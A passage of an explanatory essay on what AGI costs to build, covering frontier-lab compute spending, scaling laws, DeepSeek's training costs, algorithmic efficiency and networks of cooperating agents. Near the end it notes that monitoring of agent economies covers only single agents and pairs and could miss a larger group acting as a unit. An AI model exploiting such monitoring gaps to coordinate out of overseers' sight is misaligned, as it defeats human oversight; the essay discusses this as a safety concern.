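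The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it typically got equally good results in less than half the chip time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no acceleration.

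An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, and an expert's cost $9,123. The $4.3 million a year that Goertzel wanted for salaries would have bought about 470 attempts by experts or 15,000 by the model. Those 15,000 could use 600,000 hours of chip time, equivalent to running about 70 H100s all year. So a small team can now buy far more research than it could in 2010, although computing is a much larger share of the cost.

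It is less clear that a team could buy the missing idea this way. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions for any component that didn't already exist in the literature, and found none. The experts' submissions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention. The problems were also already defined and came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few problems that could be chance.

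Choosing what to work on is a separate skill, and probably the one a small team needs most. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. This measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about an unfashionable idea.

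Jaffe and Sherburn also added their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-improvement. If AI ran every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham's team considered plausible. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these extrapolations naive because their experiments are tiny compared with a frontier laboratory's.

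Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, it may not help a small team much. The team would be renting a model that somebody else had paid to develop, and its larger rivals could use the same one. If a team with eight chips and a laboratory with 800,000 both get their answers in half the time, the laboratory can still try 100,000 times as many things at once. It can also use its next model before anyone else can rent it.

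## What frontier laboratories have spent

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, counted 25 contributors to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020. Goertzel had budgeted for 33 people. They estimated that the computing hardware for the whole GPT-3 project, including experiments, cost $4 million, slightly less than Goertzel had planned to spend on salaries each year. Hardware made up 47–64% of the cost of the four models they examined this closely, so GPT-3 probably cost less than $10 million in total.

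A small team at OpenAI built GPT-3 after the company received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. They trained it only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions and imitate a style of writing after seeing a few examples. But it also made up facts and lost track of long tasks, so few employers could have used it in place of a person. Its successor GPT-4, released in March 2023, could pass many professional exams and write short programs that worked. GPT-4 had 284 contributors, and the hardware cost had risen to $90 million.

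### $40 million or $800 million

GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million by Cottier's main method, while the hardware it ran on cost about $800 million to buy. The first figure is much smaller because it counts only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus running costs such as electricity. Cottier's team assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. According to leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Chips of that type had been on sale for around two years, so they were worth roughly half their original price. They lost about 8% of that remaining value, or about $35 million, over the three months of training. Electricity accounts for most of the rest of the $40 million.

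Renting the same chips from a cloud company would have cost about twice as much, judging by the average for other models. So a team with $80 million could in principle have rented the chips for the run, but only if a cloud company had already spent $800 million on them in the hope of finding enough customers.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, and warned that only the best-funded organisations could afford to develop frontier models.

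### Scaling laws

Companies kept raising their budgets largely because of scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's size and the amount of training text to how well the model predicts text. Researchers measure prediction by the loss, which is the average of log(1/p) over fragments of text, where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text, so AI laboratories have been paying to improve much the same thing that Mahoney's benchmark measures.

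Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the first widely used study of these laws in 2020. Two years later a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted the formula

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of fragments in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion fragments, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten makes the run a hundred times as expensive and reduces the loss to 1.81. In other words, a hundred times as much computing removes half of the loss that it is possible to remove.

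That looks like a poor return, similar to what Mahoney found with compression programs, but it was predictable, which mattered a great deal to funders. A laboratory could train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to a much larger run before committing the money. Goertzel's potential investors had no comparable way to estimate how much closer to an AGI toddler another $5 million would bring OpenCog.

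Small improvements in prediction had also made models much more useful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but that its value grows faster than exponentially with its intelligence. If each tenfold increase in spending makes a model twenty times as valuable, a company should keep spending until it runs out of money or chips.

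The scaling laws support only the part of Altman's argument about diminishing returns. They predict loss, not which jobs a model can do or what anyone will pay for them. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, which quotes the argument, objects that economic value depends on what people want and can change while the model stays the same.

Each of OpenAI's main GPT models had used about a hundred times as much computing as the one before, but the company had some trouble continuing this trend in 2025. GPT-4.5, released that February, was a very large model, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5, released that summer, used less computing than GPT-4.5 in the text-prediction stage. This was partly because OpenAI was short of chips. A training run that continued the trend would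 have occupied about half of the company's chips for three months.

OpenAI had also found that it could make models more capable at lower cost by doing more reinforcement learning, the scored rounds of training that follow text prediction. In its account of Kaplan's essay, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the following figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score combines results from many tests.

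| Model | Loss after text prediction | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Although GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any other model in the table, o1 and o3 are more capable. The scaling laws may still be right about the first stage of training, but a laboratory can't use them alone to decide what to buy.

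### A run of 10^26 operations

To turn a number of operations into a price, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that amounts to

cost = (operations ÷ operations per chip-hour) × (price of a chip-hour).

Suppose an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips. Then 10^26 operations take

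10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 69 million hours.

At $2 an hour, this costs about $140 million. Some 32,000 chips could finish the run in three months.

Denain and Wu assume that chips are used less fully, at 15–35% of their top speed during text prediction, and that an hour of chip time costs between $1.50 and $3. The same run then costs between $120 million and $560 million. Chips are used even less fully during reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out its attempts before they can be scored and used to adjust it. At 10% of top speed and $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost $560 million.

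Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing they used. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, though he considered computing an important foundation.

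Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected much larger sums. In April 2024 he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within the following two years. Kaplan's statement doesn't cover every Claude model or any other company's models, so some developer may well have spent $1 billion on one run. But a company could evidently train a frontier model in 2026 for well under that amount.

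### Where the rest of the money goes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the speed assumed above, that many H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 40 hours. OpenAI would have needed less than 1% of that capacity to train one such model a year.

Many of the chips run experiments. If researchers have 50 ideas for improving a model and only four work, they still have to try all 50 on small models and then test the promising ones on larger models, because some improvements disappear in larger models and others cancel each other out. Researchers also use models to generate training data, and they train some models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024,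 of which about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

Cottier's team assumed that all the computing for a model came to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's total in 2024 at about ten times the cost of its final runs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Cottier's team counted operations while Denain and Wu counted dollars, and chips sit idle more often during experiments.

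The most recent breakdown comes from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the company's computing bill for the first half of the year as follows:

| Use of computing | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion |
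| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access for the public | at most $0.64 billion |
| Total | $8.95 billion |

A $140 million training run is about 2% of the top line. Internal use is the cost of running Claude on Anthropic's own work, where it is used heavily. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development and helping with more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring figures covered more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once.

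Frontier laboratories have spent less on staff than on computing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion, or 30% of its total expenses, on staff and everything else apart from computing. Research staff, including the value of their shares, accounted for 29–49% of development costs in the four older models that Cottier's team studied. Goertzel, by contrast, had set aside 86% of his budget for salaries.

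OpenAI spends more. Its audited accounts, which Zitron (2026) obtained and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, show that it spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025. Of this, $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, probably for computing. OpenAI spent another $7.5 billion providing its services, mostly on the computing that answers users' requests. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, points out that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week but only about 50 million paid.

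### Who builds the data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which spend far more on buildings and chips than any laboratory spends on research. Adding the two together would count some money twice, because the laboratories' rent helps pay for the data centres.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Amazon plans to spend the most, $220 billion. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this money goes to things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and frontier laboratories don't use most of the AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the largest user among them, accounted for about 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of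 2025.

Most of this spending counts toward the economy-wide cost, since the hardware can serve customers for years, whoever trained the model. At $740 billion a year, it would take 73 years to reach $54 trillion, the low end of the earlier range for automating the world's labour, and about 1,350 years to reach Mahoney's $1 quadrillion. If spending kept growing by 84% a year, the total would reach $1 quadrillion in about twelve years, but annual spending would exceed today's world output before then.

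Funding is already harder to find. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45 billion short a year later, as Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports, citing the Financial Times. Companies have borrowed to fill the gap, issuing more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), and lenders have begun to charge riskier companies much more.

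The laboratories have raised more money than any AI project could have expected ten years earlier. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a November Nasdaq listing that UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest share offering in history. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

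Even so, Anthropic could run out of money. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion in deals for computing capacity up to 2036, and Anthropic must pay for much of that capacity even if it doesn't need it. Amodei has said that the company could go bankrupt if he misjudged the growth in demand by one year. Világgazdaság reports that OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026.

### What the models can and can't do

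As of December 2026, frontier models can write, test and fix software, search the web and a company's files, analyse data, and draft reports and contracts. They can work on a task for hours and often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and much of its growth comes from businesses that use Claude for programming and office work.

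The models are also improving quickly at AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it has become harder to measure how good the models are. A few weeks earlier, their organisation, METR, which tests AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before.

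Models still can't do most physical work. A language model can't lay bricks, pick strawberries or change a dressing without a robot, and people still do nearly all such jobs. About a quarter of the world's workers are in farming alone.

AI falls short in desk work too, including at the companies that know the models best. METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to a summary by McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in late November that AI could not yet build its own successor, though he thought it might be able to in the near future. That month Anthropic, which can run its best model at cost, was still moving dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees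 to follow. If Claude could have done all of those jobs, the company would not have needed to take people away from other work.

So these models are not yet AGI in the economic sense, although they do a lot of what office workers do. They also fall short of OpenAI's standards. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, AGI would reportedly be achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In 2025 the company made an operating loss of $21 billion.

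OpenAI's spending on research and development gives a rough idea of the first-system cost. It came to $27 billion in 2024 and 2025 together, about a thousand times Goertzel's budget and 1/37,000 of Mahoney's $1 quadrillion. This total includes work on products that OpenAI later dropped, such as its video model Sora, and on models it had not yet released. It excludes spending before 2024 and in 2026, as well as what OpenAI got free or cheaply from others, including decades of published research and most of the text on the internet.

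The $27 billion could be well below the final cost of AGI. If the remaining abilities need ten times as much research, the first system would cost a few hundred billion dollars, still thousands of times less than Mahoney's quadrillion. His figure could be right for the first system only if the abilities that models still lack cost vastly more to develop than all the abilities they have now.

### One company's product or the world's

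Mahoney might cite Anthropic as evidence that his global system already exists. Claude runs on chips designed by Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, in data centres owned by many companies. It learned from text that hundreds of millions of people wrote. Customers all over the world pay to use it, which helps to fund the next model, so no single investor has had to finance everything. Ownership is also spread out, since Anthropic offered its shares to the public in North America, Europe, Japan and Australia. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares in the companies developing AGI, and says the present arrangement is already roughly like this.

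But most of this is also true of a car. Its steel, electronics and rubber come from several continents, thousands of investors own the manufacturer, and people around the world drive it. It is still one company's product, because one company designs it and decides how the parts fit together. If every product with worldwide suppliers and customers counts as a global system, Mahoney's prediction was bound to come true, and we learn nothing about AI in particular from it.

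He predicted that many owners would share in making the intelligence, but Anthropic's suppliers don't. If Lambda, which rents it Nvidia chips, went bankrupt, Anthropic would have to find the same amount of computing elsewhere, but Claude would be no less capable. Lambda's chips couldn't answer even one bookkeeping question if Anthropic withdrew Claude's parameters. Anthropic's management also decides when training starts. In November 2026 it postponed work on the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, without needing the other owners' agreement.

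The people who wrote the training text have a better claim to have helped make the intelligence, because the models would be useless without their writing. But they don't run any part of the system. A dictionary also depends on how millions of people use words, but its publisher decides what goes in. In Mahoney's network, people with knowledge would have run their own peers, updated them and earned money when others used them. A gardener whose advice ended up in a training set can't correct it, withdraw it from a finished model or find out how often people use it.

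The frontier laboratories have different owners, but they mostly pay to develop the same general abilities, because each wants its model to do whatever a customer asks. Mahoney expected owners to specialise and depend on one another's knowledge. Instead, the laboratories sell rival products, and if one of the five in Epoch AI's comparison closed, most of its customers could take their work to another.

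The internet they use hasn't changed the way he expected either, since customers still send their requests straight to one company's servers. So far, frontier laboratories have developed AI centrally and delivered it worldwide.

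## DeepSeek and the falling cost of matching an earlier model

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model. On many tests it did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released earlier that year. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training cost at $5.576 million, less than a quarter of what Goertzel wanted for his AGI toddler. A month later the company released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and investors around the world sold technology shares.

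### What the $5.6 million paid for

The figure is a number of chip-hours multiplied by a rental price:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million.

The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Text prediction took 2.664 million of the hours. Teaching the model to handle long documents took another 119,000, and the later rounds of training took only 5,000. DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips at once, so training took about two months.

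The number of hours is believable. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text, training takes about six operations per parameter, and the training text had 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

This works out to 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip over 2.664 million chip-hours, an ordinary speed for this hardware. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check, predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, and concludes that DeepSeek did not evade the scaling laws.

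But DeepSeek's report says the $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. If the final run accounted for 12–23% of DeepSeek's computing bill for research and development, as it did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the total bill was between $24 million and $46 million.

Salaries are extra, and the paper on R1 has nearly 200 authors. If they all worked full-time for a year at the $130,000 that Goertzel allowed, their pay alone would use up his $25 million. The $2 rent also depends on somebody having already bought the chips. At the H100's price of about $30,000, a cluster of 2,048 would cost $61 million.

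The reasoning stage was even cheaper. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, gave its cost for the first time as 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* mentions that Altman had put OpenAI's cost of "foundational model training" at much more than $100 million. The two numbers measure different things, because R1 started from the finished text predictor behind DeepSeek-V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the $294,000 comes on top of the earlier $6 million or so. It also leaves out the experiments that the team first ran on a smaller model with older chips.

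### Using less of the model, less precisely

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process any one fragment. Most of the parameters belong to small networks called experts. A typical layer has 256 of these, and a quick calculation scores how well each suits the fragment. The eight highest-scoring experts process it, along with one more that processes every fragment. Using all 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as many operations, and training would have cost about $100 million. The result would probably have been a somewhat better model, so the true saving is less than 18-fold.

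This looks a little like Mahoney's network, where messages also go only to the specialists most likely to help. DeepSeek also had to deal with congestion. When too many fragments go to one expert, the chips holding it fall behind and the other chips have to wait, so after each training step DeepSeek slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones. But these experts have one owner, who trains them together with the router, and none can answer a question alone.

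DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so one unusually large number in a block can make many of the others round to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and moved running totals to higher precision before the rounding errors could build up. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

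Slow connections between machines were another problem, since the expert a fragment needs may be on a different machine. DeepSeek sent each fragment to at most four machines and used 20 of the 132 processors on every chip to manage the traffic.

### Learning from a stronger model

For R1's first version, the team gave the text predictor a large number of problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and the training compared every solution with the rest of its group:

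advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 solutions are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the correct ones. A common older method needs a second model, usually about as big as the first, to judge how well the first is doing, and DeepSeek saved money by doing without it.

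During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown the model how to reason through a problem, but it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

Trial and error is expensive when success is rare, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has to generate roughly a thousand solutions to get one worth learning from. If a stronger model has already solved the problem, the weaker one can learn from that solution instead, which is called distillation. DeepSeek tried this on an older model, V2.5, using solutions from a model in the R1 series. V2.5's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, though its answers became twice as long. DeepSeek-V3 also learned from R1's solutions. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's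 skills on to much smaller models that other companies had published.

In all these cases the stronger model was DeepSeek's own. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team's longer account, acknowledges that some web pages in the training text contained a significant number of answers by OpenAI's models, from which DeepSeek's model may have picked up knowledge. The company says it did not deliberately add such answers in the final phase of text prediction. By 2024 it would have been hard to collect trillions of fragments of text from the web without including some of these answers.

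### The price of an answer and the cost of training

The price of using a model and the cost of training one have both fallen greatly, at different rates and for partly different reasons.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price at which customers could reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

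The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new and 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra for it. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. A reader, Nils Lehr, added that AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the fall may also come from investors covering those losses.

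Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 3.2-fold a year on AIME problems and 24.5-fold on another set of mathematics problems. It also finds that the cost of running a leading model on a test has stayed flat or risen, because newer models are bigger. Customers have mostly used the savings to get better answers.

For the company, the relevant trend is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score, and then used the formula

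capability = k × log(training operations) + b.

Here k is the benefit of more computing when the method stays the same, and b measures how good the method is. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the models differ in size but share a method, so any difference in capability comes from the computing. This gave a k of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

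e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

Plausible estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, depending on which Llama family is used to set k. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, whose training depends on someone else's computing. The price trend includes those models, along with cheaper chips and better ways of running a finished model, which may be why that trend is faster.

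Efficiency was improving long before language models became a business. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019, matching the three Toronto researchers' 2012 image recognition network took 44 times less computing, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

### A $100 million result three years later

At sixfold a year, a result that costs $100 million today costs

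$100 million ÷ 6^3 ≈ $0.46 million

in three years. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after three years |
|---|---|
| None (low end for Ho and colleagues) | $100 million |
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | $20 million |
| 6-fold (central estimate for Ho and colleagues) | $460,000 |
| 16-fold | $24,000 |
| 50-fold (high end for Ho and colleagues) | $800 |

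The 16-fold rate comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post about how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls. Its median estimate is 16-fold per year. The average is close to 60-fold because the cost fell extremely fast for a few levels of ability.

The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate for three years. It also assumes that methods improve as quickly for enormous training runs as for small ones, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. It covers only the computing for the final run and leaves out costs that don't fall sixfold a year, such as salaries and payments to lawyers for writing training examples.

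Renting the chips for GPT-4's final training run would have cost about $80 million. If the cost of matching a model fell sixfold each year, matching GPT-4 would have cost $3.5 million when DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later. DeepSeek spent $5.6 million and got a considerably better model. It beat an early GPT-4 about 86% of the time on Arena-Hard, a test in which another model judges the answers. The sixfold rate therefore fits this case fairly well, though DeepSeek also had newer chips.

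### Why following is cheaper

DeepSeek was matching models that already existed, so its case does not show that anyone with a few million dollars can build AGI by waiting a little.

DeepSeek-V3 is based on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Google researchers also published important earlier work on dividing a transformer into experts. A follower who learns which of a frontier laboratory's ideas worked can skip the failed experiments. Even a laboratory that doesn't publish its methods shows others what is possible when it releases a model. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which did much better on mathematics by reasoning at length, but didn't explain how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the full version of o1.

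Besides copying earlier work, DeepSeek developed new ways to balance the experts and to compare solutions within a group. It published both methods, along with R1's parameters, so the next follower had even less to pay for.

Suppose the final training run for the first AGI costs $10 billion. If the cost of matching it falls sixfold a year, it reaches $25 million after about three years and four months. On these assumptions, a project with Goertzel's budget could afford the computing for AGI, but somebody else would have had it for years. The claim that AGI is beyond modest budgets would therefore stop being true within a few years of the first system. Mahoney's estimate of the total depends more on the price of answers than on the cost of training, because most of the expense of automating the economy comes from running the copies.

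Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have stayed close behind the frontier. *The biggest bet in history* estimates the lag at about eight months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several tests.

A developer that matches an earlier model's test scores may still not have a system that can replace a worker. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave some of its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capability index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six met the standard it expects of employees. A developer that matched either model perfectly would therefore still not have AGI in the economic sense.

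### What a shortage of chips does

The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023. Chinese companies make their own AI chips, but far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The chip shortage matters little for a training run like DeepSeek-V3's. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could in principle have supplied its chip-hours in under two hours, and a company with a hundredth of that capacity would need about a week. The shortage is a bigger problem for experiments. A laboratory with few chips has to choose which ideas to test, and ideas that have already worked for somebody else are safer choices. The shortage therefore probably makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to lead than to follow.

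Serving customers also takes chips. DeepSeek's recommended setup for running DeepSeek-V3 efficiently uses 32 chips to process requests and 320 to generate answers. At $30,000 each, the 352 chips would cost $10.6 million, nearly twice as much as the training run. DeepSeek concedes that this could be a burden for small teams. They can rent the model from a company that has the hardware, but then they depend on that company, much as they would depend on OpenAI.

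### The bet on a new idea

Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, thinks the first AGI could also be cheap by the standards of the AI boom. In *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm a16z (Domingos and Casado, 2024), he accepts that huge investments make sense if the scaling laws hold and lead to human-level intelligence. But he predicts that "we do not need a trillion dollars to reach AGI at all", which would make a trillion a very bad investment.

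Much of the field's history supports him. When Google's researchers introduced the transformer, they trained their largest model on eight chips in three and a half days. R1's reasoning stage cost about a twentieth as much as the text-prediction training before it, yet R1 scored twice DeepSeek-V3's 39.2% on AIME. The yearly sixfold gain in efficiency also comes from better methods, and the best ones may not be expensive to find. If today's models learn very wastefully, one discovery could make most of the planned data centres unnecessary for building AGI, though perhaps not for running billions of copies.

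Some investors have backed this view. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three Toronto researchers, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees, and had raised $3 billion by late 2025. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop AI that learns how the physical world behaves rather than mainly predicting text. Sutskever has argued that the gap in computing power between such a company and its larger rivals is smaller than it seems, because the rivals need so many of their chips to serve customers.

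He has a point, but Anthropic spent about $1 billion a month on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, excluding computing for customers. All the money Safe Superintelligence had raised would have covered three months of that. A new method also has to work at a useful scale before anyone can sell it.

Domingos could easily be right about the trillion dollars, but that wouldn't help a small project much. OpenAI spent $27 billion on research and development in 2024 and 2025, which is less than 3% of a trillion dollars but more than any small project could raise. Even the laboratories betting on ideas instead of size have raised at least 40 times what Goertzel asked for.

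## AI agents working together over the internet

Somebody could connect existing models instead of paying for a better one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear this way, in a network of agents that have complementary skills but aren't individually general. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, call this the patchwork hypothesis. By AGI they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do, which is a stricter standard than being able to do most paid work.

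In their example, several agents produce a report on a company's finances. One agent divides up the work and assigns the search for news and official filings to a second. A third extracts the figures from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse them, and the first turns the results into a report. The example is dated because a frontier model can now do all of these jobs itself. But every model still has gaps in its abilities, and the argument depends only on those gaps differing between agents.

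Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork of agents could improve suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for dividing up tasks. They would still count the network as AGI, in a weaker sense, even if it included some people, as long as the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs such as manual work.

It could be hard to tell when such a network has become generally capable. One suggested sign is a group of agents that routinely does what no member can do alone, over a wide range of tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains why this is difficult to test. Agents join, leave and adapt to one another, so it isn't clear which system to test, and the same starting point can lead to different results. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs institutions for an economy of agents, says that its monitoring covers only single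 agents and pairs. That monitoring could miss a larger group that had begun to work as a unit.

### Drexler's services

The best-known precursor of this idea is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), by Eric Drexler, who had compared markets with ecosystems in 1988. Drexler objected that most studies of very advanced AI imagined a mind pursuing its own goals. He preferred to focus on what AI systems do, which is provide services. A service does a limited task, such as translating a page or checking a circuit design, with limited time and resources. He called a complete collection of these services Comprehensive AI Services.

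The collection can be complete because developing a new service is a series of tasks that AI can learn to do. Drexler wrote in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), "Automated service development is general intelligence". Suppose nobody has a program that recognises tomato diseases. One service could collect photographs of leaves, another could train a classifier on them, and a third could test it. In this way, the collection can handle tasks that none of its existing services can.

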